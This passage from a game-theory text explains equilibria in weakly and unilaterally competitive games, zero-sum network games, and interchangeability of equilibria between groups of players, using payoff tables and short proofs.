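| **d** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

The only pure equilibrium is (u,l). Both rows guarantee Player 1 exactly 0, the best available guarantee, but (d,l) is not an equilibrium because Player 2 would switch to r and get 2 instead of 1. The switch leaves Player 1's payoff at 0, which only the weak condition allows. Player 1 therefore can't find an equilibrium strategy just by looking for the best guarantee. Interchangeability still holds, since d belongs to no pure equilibrium.

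In another of De Wolf's weakly competitive games, even equal guarantees don't produce an equilibrium:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **d** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Player 1 can guarantee 1 by playing d, and Player 2 can hold Player 1 to 1 by playing l. Likewise, Player 2 can guarantee 1 by playing l, and Player 1 can hold Player 2 to 1 by playing u. So each player's best guarantee equals the limit that the opponent can impose. In an antagonistic game, this equality would ensure a saddle point. Here, none of the four strategy pairs is an equilibrium, because Player 1 leaves (u,l) for d, Player 2 then moves to r, Player 1 returns to u, and Player 2 returns to l. De Wolf proves that, under the full condition, a two-player game has an equilibrium exactly when each player's best guarantee equals the limit that the opponent can impose.

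### More than two competitors

Kats and Thisse proved that all equilibria of a weakly unilaterally competitive game have the same payoffs, however many players there are. If the game is unilaterally competitive, the equilibria are also interchangeable. De Wolf derived both results from the payoffs that strategies guarantee. In a weakly unilaterally competitive game, every equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the equilibrium payoff, even if all the other players change strategy together. In a unilaterally competitive game that has an equilibrium, a combination of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when each player's strategy maximizes that player's guaranteed payoff.

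Iimura (2017), in *Unilaterally competitive games with more than two players*, proves the last result by reducing it to antagonistic games. With Player 1's strategy fixed, Player 1 loses whenever another player gains by switching strategies, and gains whenever another player loses by switching. If the others minimize Player 1's payoff, none of them can gain by switching, so they are in equilibrium among themselves. All equilibria among the others for that fixed strategy give Player 1 the same payoff, so that payoff is the minimum in every one. The others therefore act like a single opponent who wants Player 1 to lose. We can repeat this argument for each player, each time applying the theorem that equilibria are pairs of optimal strategies.

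Iimura proves that every unilaterally competitive game with three or more players has an equilibrium in pure strategies if the strategy sets are finite, or if they are compact and the payoffs are continuous. Such games are also strongly solvable in Nash's sense. The existence result does not extend to two players, since matching pennies is unilaterally competitive but has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

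De Wolf's three-player example shows how this works. Player 1 chooses u or d, Player 2 chooses l or r, and Player 3 chooses A or B. Each row below stands for one pair of choices by Players 1 and 2, and each cell lists the three payoffs in order:

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 chooses A | Player 3 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **u and l** | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 7, 1 |
| **u and r** | 7, 1, 3 | 6, 0, 4 |
| **d and l** | 1, 3, 7 | 4, 6, 0 |
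| **d and r** | 0, 4, 6 | 5, 5, 5 |

The only pure equilibrium is (u,l,A), where everyone gets 2. Each player's strategy there guarantees 2, and their other strategy guarantees only 0. Everyone would get 5 at (d,r,B), but any player could then gain 1 by switching. Players who take turns making profitable switches can return to where they started. If they start at (u,r,A) and Players 3, 2 and 1 switch in that order, twice over, all six switches are profitable and the last one brings them back to (u,r,A). But Player 2 could instead switch to l at (u,r,A), which leads directly to the equilibrium. Iimura proves that from any starting point in such a game, some sequence of profitable switches ends in an equilibrium.

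The equilibrium set can also have a simpler shape when strategies are ordered, as prices are. Iimura reports a result he obtained with Watanabe for finite unilaterally competitive games in which no player's payoff falls and then rises again as that player's own strategy increases. If such a game has pure equilibria, each player's equilibrium strategies are consecutive, so the rectangle of equilibria has no gaps.

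Few games remain unilaterally competitive when players can use mixed strategies. In the three-player example, suppose Player 3 chooses B and Player 2 tosses a fair coin. Player 1 then averages 4.5 with either u or d, but Player 2 averages 3.5 against u and 5.5 against d. Player 1 can change Player 2's payoff without changing their own, which the definition forbids. De Wolf and Iimura both note that games meeting the condition in mixed strategies tend to have many dominated strategies.

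### Zero-sum games on networks

Another way to extend antagonistic games to more players is to let them play several two-player games at once. In a network game, each player is a point in a network, and each link is a game between the two players it connects. A player must use the same strategy in all their games and receives the sum of the payoffs. Cai, Candogan and colleagues study the case in which all the players' payoffs add up to zero in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*.

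In one example, each evader chooses an exit, and each inspector watches one of the exits in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for every evader caught, and an evader who gets away wins 1. The payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum.

Zero-sum network games have a convex set of equilibria, unlike three-player zero-sum games in general, and we can find equilibria by linear programming. For any combination of mixed strategies, we can add up the payoffs that the players would get from their best replies to it. Their actual payoffs add up to zero, so this sum equals the total of what each player could gain by switching alone. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the combination is an equilibrium. Each payoff in a network game is a sum over links, so it never contains a product of two opponents' probabilities.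 Each player's best-reply payoff is therefore a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. The sum of these payoffs is also convex, so the combinations where it is zero form a convex set.

Even when the equilibria form a convex set, players cannot always swap strategies between them, and a player's payoff can differ from one equilibrium to another. Cai and colleagues show this with two examples, both built entirely from matching pennies.

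In their first game, three players, a, b and c, are in a row. Player a always shows heads, while b and c can choose. Player a wins 1 from b if their coins match, and otherwise b wins 1 from a. Likewise, b wins 1 from c if their coins match, and otherwise c wins 1 from b. In every equilibrium, c shows heads. Player b then breaks even whether it shows heads or tails, and can show heads with any probability q up to ½. With a larger q, c would switch to tails. The equilibria are therefore interchangeable, but their payoffs differ, because a averages 2q − 1 and c averages 1 − 2q. By choosing q, b decides how much money passes from a to c. Player a has no choice, and the sum of b's and c's payoffs depends only on what b does, so for b and c this is a zero-sum equivalent game.

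The second game links all three players and lets each of them choose. Player a wants to match b, b wants to match c, and c wants to match a, so each also wants to differ from the player trying to match them. If all three show heads or all three show tails, everyone breaks even and nobody can gain by switching. But if a shows tails while b and c show heads, c loses 2 and could win 2 by switching.

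With mixed strategies, the equilibria of the second game are exactly the combinations in which all three players show heads with the same probability. They form a diagonal line in the cube whose axes are the three probabilities, and everyone's payoff is 0 at every point on it. So equilibrium strategies can be swapped only in the first game, and all equilibria give the same payoffs only in the second, even though every pair of linked players is playing an antagonistic game.

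In network games, a player's equilibrium strategies can also differ from the strategy with the best guarantee. In the first game, c's best guarantee is an average of 0, from tossing a fair coin. No equilibrium uses this strategy, because b's best reply to it is to show tails, and c would then rather show heads.

### Interchangeability between chosen players

When a game with many players isn't solvable, some of its players may still be able to choose their equilibrium strategies independently. Two groups of players, A and B, are interchangeable, written A ∥ B, if for any two equilibria, some equilibrium combines A's strategies from the first with B's strategies from the second. Players outside the two groups may have to change their strategies. In a two-player game with one player in each group, this is the original definition of interchangeability.

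Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1, and everyone wins 1 if the sum is even and nothing if it is odd. The pure equilibria are the four combinations with an even sum, because if the sum were odd, any player could gain by switching. Any two players are interchangeable, because whatever they choose, the third can make the sum even. But one player is not interchangeable with the other two together. If the first takes 0 from (0,0,0) and the others take 1 and 0 from (1,1,0), the sum is odd, so the result is not an equilibrium. Naumov and Protzman (2014) use games with the same kind of parity condition in the proofs in *Conditional Interchangeability of Nash Equilibria*.

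Random variables behave like this too. If we toss two fair coins and record whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together any two determine the third. The similarity is not a coincidence. Naumov and Nicholls proved that four rules give all the general laws of interchangeability between separate groups of players:

- Every group is interchangeable with the empty group.
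- If A ∥ B, then B ∥ A.
- If A is interchangeable with B and C together, then A ∥ B.
- If A ∥ B, and A and B together are interchangeable with C, then A is interchangeable with B and C together.

Geiger, Paz and Pearl had already shown that the same rules describe independence between groups of random variables.

To prove the last rule, let e and f be equilibria. Since A ∥ B, some equilibrium g agrees with e on A and with f on B. Since A and B together are interchangeable with C, some equilibrium h agrees with g on A and B and with f on C. Then h agrees with e on A and with f on B and C.

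Naumov and Protzman also consider what happens when one player's strategy is fixed. In their example, players a, b and c each choose an integer, and each wins a dollar if all three numbers are even or all three are odd. Among the equilibria in which b chooses a particular number, a and c are interchangeable, because their numbers must both be even if b's is even and both odd if b's is odd. But suppose b publicly commits to an even number before the others choose. If a and c both choose odd numbers, nobody wins, and neither can change that alone. This is a new equilibrium, because b can no longer switch to an odd number. Now a and c are not interchangeable, because combining one player's odd number from this equilibrium with the other's even number from an equilibrium where everyone wins does not give an equilibrium.

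The players who can't choose independently don't have to be close to one another. *Equilibria Interchangeability in Cellular Games* (2014), by the same two authors, considers an infinite row of players who all have the same payoff rule, which depends only on a player's own strategy and those of the two neighbors. In the simplest example, the strategies 0, 1 and 2 form a circle, and a player wins by choosing the same strategy as the neighbor on the left or the next one around the circle. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 2, but a 2 can't come directly after a 0, so adjacent players are not interchangeable. Players farther apart are interchangeable in this example, because the players between them can fill in the missing steps.

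Naumov and Protzman prove that players in such a row can be interchangeable with everyone nearby but not with more distant players. They construct a game in which every player is interchangeable with the 999 nearest players on each side but not with the player 1,000 places away. In the version for players two places apart, the player in the middle prevents certain combinations of the two neighbors' strategies from occurring in equilibrium. If the neighbors choose one of these combinations, the middle player does better by starting games of matching pennies with them, and these games have no equilibrium in pure strategies.
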